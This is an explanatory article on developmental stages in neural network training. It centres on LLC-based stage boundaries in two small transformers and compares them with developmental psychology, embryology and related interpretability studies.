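The second model was a transformer with about 50,000 parameters, trained for 500,000 steps on linear regression. Each sequence contains up to eight examples, each with four input numbers and an output that is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The weights differ between sequences, so the model has to infer them from the earlier examples, which makes this a simple test of in-context learning. The changes in loss and LLC are again from the first version, for one training run.

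| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The model learns to predict close to zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It acquires in-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs, and weights collapse near the output |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
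| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

A model that ignores the earlier examples does best by predicting zero, because the weights average zero across sequences. LR1 therefore resembles LM1, in which the language model makes the best prediction it can from the current token alone. Early in LR2, the model gets better at using the first few examples but temporarily worse at using later ones.

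In LR3 and LR4, the model keeps improving slightly on typical sequences but becomes less robust, making larger errors when the inputs are bigger than usual. At the same time, many weights in its normalisation layers go to zero. These layers rescale the numbers passing through the network and multiply each by a learned weight. If that weight is zero, the number carries no information, and some later parameters can vary without affecting the output. This degeneracy should lower the LLC, and the LLC does fall. The weights went to zero without weight decay or any other explicit pressure towards small weights.

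The researchers conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC, but they do not know how much. Their argument strictly requires weights of exactly zero, and they do not know how close to zero is close enough.

### Repeat runs and a comparison with curvature

To see whether the stages depended on chance, Hoogland and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds, which changed the initial parameters and the order of the data. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, but in three of them LM5 split into further stages. The LLC estimates are noisy late in the language model's training, and the researchers draw no conclusions from the extra stages. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5 with very little variation. These results are good evidence that the early pattern in the LLC curve comes from the set-up rather than from chance in a single run.

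They also checked whether more familiar measures, based on the Hessian, would have revealed the same boundaries. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For the regression model, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues and its largest eigenvalue showed only one of the four boundaries. The curvature also began to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and began to rise around step 120,000, while the LLC was falling.

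The LLC estimates therefore contain information that these summaries of curvature don't. The comparison takes the LLC boundaries as its standard, though, so it doesn't show that the extra boundaries are correct. The ordinary loss curve does better than the Hessian here, since it clearly shows the regression model's first two boundaries.

### Technical limits

The most basic problem is that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one. If the loss can still fall, the sampling walk might just move downhill. Hoogland and colleagues reply that their estimates were stable throughout training when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough, and that earlier work had also found sensible results away from minima. They call a theoretical explanation an open problem. One possibility they mention, alluding to Waddington, is that the network stays in a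 moving equilibrium, so each checkpoint is at a critical point of some landscape other than the loss.

Chen and Murfet (2025) later offered a partial explanation in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They divided the patterns in a body of text into modes of different strengths, much as Saxe and colleagues had done for the features of living things. They proved, under certain assumptions, that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a certain size. An estimate then describes the landscape for a simplified version of the data, with β controlling how much detail remains. A network could be at a minimum for the simplified data but not for the full data. This helps with a checkpoint in the middle of training only if the network is near such a minimum, which is a further assumption.

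The boundaries also depend on how the procedure is set up. The slope against log time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the number of steps so far, so an LLC that rises by 1 every 1,000 steps has a slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 20 at step 20,000. The same slow drift can therefore count as a pause early in training but not later. Hoogland and colleagues chose log time because the LLC changes less as training goes on. They acknowledge that checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the threshold also matter, but point out that once these are fixed, a computer can find the stages without further judgement.

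The threshold matters for four of the eight boundaries, the ends of LM1, LM4, LR1 and LR3. These are pauses in a continuing rise or fall of the LLC, and a stricter threshold could remove some of them. The end of LM1, however, has the strongest support from other measures, so the case for it does not depend on the threshold alone. The other four boundaries are peaks or troughs, where the LLC changes direction, and they would be in the same place on either time scale.

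No full theory explains the stages in which the LLC falls. The free-energy crossing worked out above goes from a simple region to a complex one, and deep linear networks likewise learn increasingly complex approximations. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would lower the free energy, which fits LR3 and LR4, where the loss hardly changes. But an ideal Bayesian learner would have favoured the simpler solution from the start. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the later move to it may come from a difference between gradient training and Bayesian learning. The fall in LM3 is small and they have no clear mechanism for it, though it recurred in all five runs.

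The study also did not test causation. Changes in degeneracy coincide with changes in structure and behaviour, but the researchers did not alter a network's degeneracy to see whether its development changed. A collapse of weights might cause the LLC to fall, or something about how gradient training works might cause both.

### How the paper changed

The first version, from February 2024, reported "discrete developmental stages", which Hoogland and colleagues found using the LLC and a method they called essential dynamics. For the second method, they recorded a model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs throughout training, reduced these to three main dimensions, and plotted training as a curve. They then looked for "forms", a term from Thom, which were points where the curve turned sharply or seemed to circle a fixed centre in every view of it.

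In the language model they found forms at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the ends of LM2 and LM4. In the regression model they found four, three roughly near boundaries and one well inside LR4. This was modest support for the boundaries, since a random walk can also produce regular turns in this kind of picture. The final version leaves out essential dynamics, which they developed in a separate paper, so its boundaries depend on the LLC alone.

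The abstract of a workshop version, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers* by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, covered only the language model. In February 2025, Hoogland et al. changed the main paper's title to *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. In August 2025, in the version for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they replaced "Drives" with "and". In the new abstract, they describe "distinct periods of change in loss landscape degeneracy" and call the link with development "suggestive". In 2024 they had conjectured that training would follow a simple large-scale path even in much larger models, but in the final version they present the two transformers as case studies and don't claim that other transformers develop in the same way.

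## Does "stage" mean the same thing in a neural network?

In the cusp model, which psychologists took from catastrophe theory, a child is in a stage while settled in one of two stable states, and the jump between them is brief. Hoogland and colleagues use "stage" for the opposite part of the curve, when the network is changing, and treat a pause in that change as the boundary between stages.

The reversal comes from a difference in model size. Earlier work on very small networks had found rapid transitions between ways of encoding the data, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC. Hoogland and colleagues expected such changes to be more gradual in larger models, with only brief stability between them, so they called these periods of change stages rather than transitions.

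This usage is closer to the named periods of an embryo's development. Gastrulation, for example, is a time of rearrangement, not a stable state. The numbered Carnegie stages fit neither usage because they are only a convention.

Other researchers who work with the LLC have kept the older usage. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers. The network steers a simulated mouse around an 11-by-11 grid and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The reward shrinks the longer the mouse takes. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The researchers replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the network's expected reward and the best possible one.

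Regret fell in steps. Elliott and colleagues call the plateaus phases and the quick changes between them phase transitions. In the first phase, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. In the second, it took a shortest path to the top-left corner, choosing one through the cheese if possible. In the third, it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the mean LLC estimate was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and it rose steeply at the transitions. Under the rule that Hoogland and colleagues used, each steep rise on the same curves would be a stage and each plateau a boundary.

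Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these 25 runs because those settings most often produced two transitions, so the figures show the clearest examples of this kind of training. Even in these runs, the LLC estimate drifted down late in the third phase while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. So the network's parameters can still change during a phase when its behaviour looks stable.

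### Does training have a fixed order?

Whichever part of the curve counts as a stage, researchers can compare training with the criteria that psychologists applied to children.

| Criterion | In children | What would meet it in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Every child goes through the stages in the same order | Separate training runs learn the same things in the same order |
| Difference in kind | Older children reason by different rules | The network solves a task by a new method, not by the old one done better |
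| One structure across many tasks | Children master tasks with the same logic at about the same time | Abilities that need the same rule appear together |
| Discontinuity | Catastrophe flags appear, above all hysteresis | The same flags appear during training |

Fixed order has the best support. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with different random seeds, and gave each model 96 tests every 100 steps. In a typical test, the model passed an item if it gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a matching ungrammatical one. All the models ended above chance on 64 of the tests. For each model, they ranked these 64 tests by how long the model took to reach 90% of its final accuracy. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.743.

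They also compared the models with the recorded speech of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged from 18 months to nearly six, using three constructions: simple sentences, questions with words such as "what", and relative clauses. Children acquire them in that order, and so did 46 of the 48 models, when about eight would be expected to by chance. But the models shared an architecture and a training text, so this is closer to one repeated result than to 46 independent ones. The tests also differed, because the children had to use a construction in speech, whereas the models had to make a verb agree with its subject. The models did no better than chance when another noun in a relative clause fit the wrong verb form, so they matched the children's order without having learned the grammar of the third construction.

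Evanson and colleagues concluded that the models learned these skills in parallel rather than sequentially. They define learning as sequential when a harder skill does not begin to develop until the model has mastered the easier ones. They sorted the tests into early, middle and late groups, and found that performance on 95% of the tests was already improving within the first 300 steps.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same type of model. They compared a model's next-word predictions in contrasting contexts. For example, a trained model predicts a recipient such as "family" after "gave the money to the", and a place such as "airport" after "went to the". They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and increases as they become more different.

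Before step 100, the model began to distinguish verbs that need an object from verbs that don't. By about step 300, it began to separate classes of verb, such as verbs of giving and verbs of moving, and at around step 1,000 or later it began to handle relative clauses. The order was the same in three runs, and each measure stayed near zero until the ability it tracked began to appear. Jian and Manning describe these as discrete learning stages.

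Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams measured learning. Jian and Manning note that they measured predictions about a construction directly, whereas subject–verb agreement is only a proxy. Accuracy on sentence pairs can also rise for other reasons. For example, the models in the 2023 study favoured plural verbs early in training, which raised their scores on plural items and lowered them on singular ones. Averaging the tests in groups could also have hidden separate onsets. Two of the three onsets that Jian and Manning found fall within roughly the first 300 steps, which Evanson and colleagues treated as the start of training, although the steps are only roughly comparable because the models learned from different text.

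The results also conflict less than they seem to. In the 2026 study, the difference between giving and moving verbs kept growing until step 3,000, well after the model had started learning relative clauses. Skills began at different times but then improved together, which is not sequential learning by the 2023 definition. A late onset doesn't imply a discontinuity either, since a deep linear network also learns some things late, along smooth S-shaped curves.

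For simpler behaviour, the order extends well beyond GPT-2. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints from transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and from small models of two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. For each checkpoint, it used a regression to predict the model's word probabilities from three inputs: how common a word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context.

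In the first phase, the weight on word frequency rises. In the second, it falls while the weight on five-word sequences rises, and in the third, the weights level off. Every model went through these phases, though at different times, which is strong evidence for a common order. The pattern resembles the move from token pairs to longer sequences in LM1 and LM2. But Michaelov and colleagues did not test for a discontinuity, and the boundary between their first two phases is just the point where the weight on word frequency peaks.

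The order may have ordinary causes. Michaelov and colleagues suspect that the next-word prediction task largely determines it, and both language-learning teams note that models may learn common constructions first. In the induction circuit, one part depends on another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, describes a 2022 experiment by Catherine Olsson and colleagues that tested this dependence. Olsson's team built the function of the first-layer heads into the architecture. One-layer models then acquired an in-context learning ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner.

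A network can also skip a phase. Elliott and colleagues found that every run skipped the second phase when they placed the cheese at random in 60% or 70% of episodes and the reward shrank by only 1% per step. In Piaget's theory, children may reach a stage late, but they do not skip any.

### Difference in kind and shared structure

Some changes during training are qualitative. A mouse that heads for the cheese follows a different rule from one that heads for the corner, rather than a more accurate version of the same rule. Similarly, an induction circuit gives a language model a new method rather than a better memory for common sequences.

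A new method can also develop gradually beside the old one. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Barez and colleagues describe this in networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The circuit that computes the answer grows steadily while scores on new examples are still poor. Scores jump once this circuit dominates and the network discards what it had memorised. For a time the network contains both methods, much as the transitional children in the conservation study used both rules.

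There is less support for Piaget's claim that a single structure governs many tasks. Jian and Manning found that their model learned relative clauses at a median of step 950 with verbs such as "speak" and "meet", but only at step 1,900 with verbs such as "give" and "sell". The grammar is the same in both cases, so this looks like a version of décalage. The induction circuit is more general, because it can continue a repeated pattern whatever the words are, but it governs only one of the kinds of prediction the model makes during LM4.

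### Is there a discontinuity?

A sudden rise in scores is weak evidence of a discontinuity in networks, as it was in children, partly because the scoring method can produce the rise. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the model gets 11% of answers right. If the probability rises to 0.95, it gets 60% right. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this kind of scoring explains the sudden abilities others had reported in language models.

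Barez and colleagues accept the argument for some abilities but not all, because researchers have also found sharp changes in measures without such thresholds. Even these sharp changes may have gradual causes. In one set of controlled experiments they cite, many attention heads slowly took on induction-like behaviour, but their combined effect was abrupt.

Hoogland and colleagues did not test for catastrophe flags, and an LLC plateau is not one of them. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) reports critical slowing down, one of the stronger flags, but in the text that models generate rather than at a stage boundary in training. The control variable is temperature, which sets how random a model's choice of words is. At intermediate temperatures, the proportion of proper nouns takes longer to settle as the text goes on. This effect first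 appears around step 100 of training.

*Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) studies training, but in an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Narrower networks took longer to reach a given loss, and the trend suggested a critical width at which they would never reach it. Because this result compares networks of different sizes rather than moments in one network's training, a more direct test for stages would be to disturb one transformer's parameters at many checkpoints and see whether it takes longer to recover near a stage boundary.

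A 2020 experiment by Jonathan Frankle's team, described by Barez and colleagues, is relevant to divergence, the flag in which nearly identical starting points lead to very different results. The team restarted copies of a network from the same checkpoint with different random noise. Copies that separated early in training could end in different low-loss regions, with a higher loss on the straight line between them, while those that separated later ended in connected regions. Small differences matter more early in training, as they do near the top of Waddington's landscape, but networks in different regions may still behave alike.

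The share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and the rate at which the reward shrinks would both be good control variables for a test of hysteresis. Elliott and colleagues kept both fixed within each run, so their results cannot show whether the mouse would keep a new strategy after the conditions that produced it had gone.

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the stricter definition. It uses two summary measures to track how a model's internal representation of a document changes from layer to layer. In 156 networks with random parameters, representations near a central point tended to approach it in one direction and move away from it in another, whereas in eight trained models they approached it in both.

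The researchers treat the training step as a control variable and interpret the training of one model, Pythia-1.4B, as a phase transition. Catastrophe theory describes events such as a resting point changing from unstable to stable, but the change here divides training into only two periods. It also concerns the path of a document through the layers, whereas a stage of training concerns the path of the parameters over time.

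### A language model as an embryo

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, took the comparison with biology further. They used the same language model as Hoogland and colleagues and measured how each of its 16 attention heads affects its prediction of a token. Their measure, called susceptibility, is a covariance over small random changes to the parameters:

χ = −Cov(ΔL, ℓ − L)

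L is the model's overall loss, ΔL is the rise in L due to changes in one head, and ℓ is the loss on one token. If changes that harm the model overall harm its prediction of this token even more, χ is negative, and the head probably supports the prediction. If χ is positive, the head probably works against it.

Each token in its context therefore has 16 numbers, which Wang and colleagues compare to the activity of a cell's genes. They used UMAP, a program that biologists also use, to place tokens with similar numbers close together on a two-dimensional map. At the end of training, the map showed a long, thin shape with a head, tail, back and belly, which they named the "rainbow serpent". It is long because 95% of the variance lies along a single direction, which reflects whether the attention heads, on the whole, support or suppress a token.

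Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the serpent thickens as tokens that complete a repeated pattern move towards the belly. The induction circuit forms during this period, so the map recovers a known development. It also reveals a previously unknown one, in which spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces split off from the body to form what the researchers call a "spacing fin". Tokens farther out along the fin usually have more spaces before them, which suggests that the model counts spaces, though the researchers do not yet know how.

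They repeated the analysis on three more training runs with different seeds, for four in all. The maps were very similar, with the same kinds of token in the same places, even though different attention heads performed the computations. This is good evidence that the overall arrangement comes from the architecture and the data, at least in a model this small.

UMAP keeps neighbours together but distorts long distances, so the serpent's outline in these maps means little. The fin is more reliable because it depends on which tokens are neighbours, and it stayed separate at step 9,000 when the researchers ran UMAP with almost three times as many neighbours. Its size may still reflect how they divided text into tokens, which left many spaces as separate tokens.

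The maps are also not an independent check on the stages, because the researchers used the stage boundaries to choose which checkpoints to show. Their measurements throughout training show that the induction tokens start to change slowly at around step 2,000, well inside LM2.

The biological names add nothing to the measurement, since "back" and "belly" are just labels for the two ends of a statistical axis. The comparison can also mislead, because an embryo's cells are parts of the animal, whereas the points on this map, including those in the spacing fin, are pieces of text that the researchers gave to the model. Wang and colleagues conjecture, in the spirit of Thom, that changes in the map reflect changes in the geometry of the loss landscape, but they did not test this.

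Biology's more useful contribution is geneticists' method of looking for genes whose activity rises and falls together, without deciding beforehand what those genes do. The researchers used a similar approach to find the spacing tokens.

### Can stages help to predict a transition?

The founders of developmental interpretability hoped that developers could intervene in training, but this would require advance warning of transitions. Barez and colleagues judge that the evidence for the LLC is still largely retrospective. Researchers find changes in the LLC curve after training and match them to events they already know about. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

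Hoogland and colleagues draw stage boundaries in a way that makes prediction difficult. A pause in a rising curve is recognisable only after the curve starts to rise again, and a peak only after the curve starts to fall, by which time the next stage has begun.

Other internal signs sometimes appear before a change in behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite a language model that developed attention to grammatical structure before its scores on a grammar test improved. But in nearly all these cases, researchers learned what to look for by studying the finished model, then looked for it in earlier checkpoints.

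Researchers can forecast some abilities before they appear, but these forecasts do not depend on stages. Charlie Snell and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much sooner the ability appeared. From this they could predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

### "Stage" or "period"?

The best reason to keep the word "stage" is that embryologists use it without requiring a discontinuity. The number of training steps, like an embryo's age, is a poor guide to development, since the models that Michaelov and colleagues studied reached the same phases at different steps. Saying that two models are at the same stage tells readers what the models have in common even when their step counts differ. The word also implies that a new run will go through the same sequence, which researchers can check.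 "Period" doesn't imply this, since it could refer to any stretch of training.

The case for "period" is that "stage" could mislead readers. To a psychologist, "stage" suggests a stable way of thinking, a break with the previous one, and perhaps a single structure behind many abilities. Hoogland and colleagues demonstrated none of these, and in two of their ten stages they found no significant change in behaviour or structure. Researchers who use the LLC also disagree about whether to name the plateau or the change. "Phase transition" is no clearer, since Barez and colleagues define it broadly enough to include gradual changes.

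"Period" is a safer word than "stage" for a division that researchers have found in only one model. "Stage" is easier to defend when the same sequence recurs across seeds and architectures, as long as the writer says which part of the curve the word refers to.
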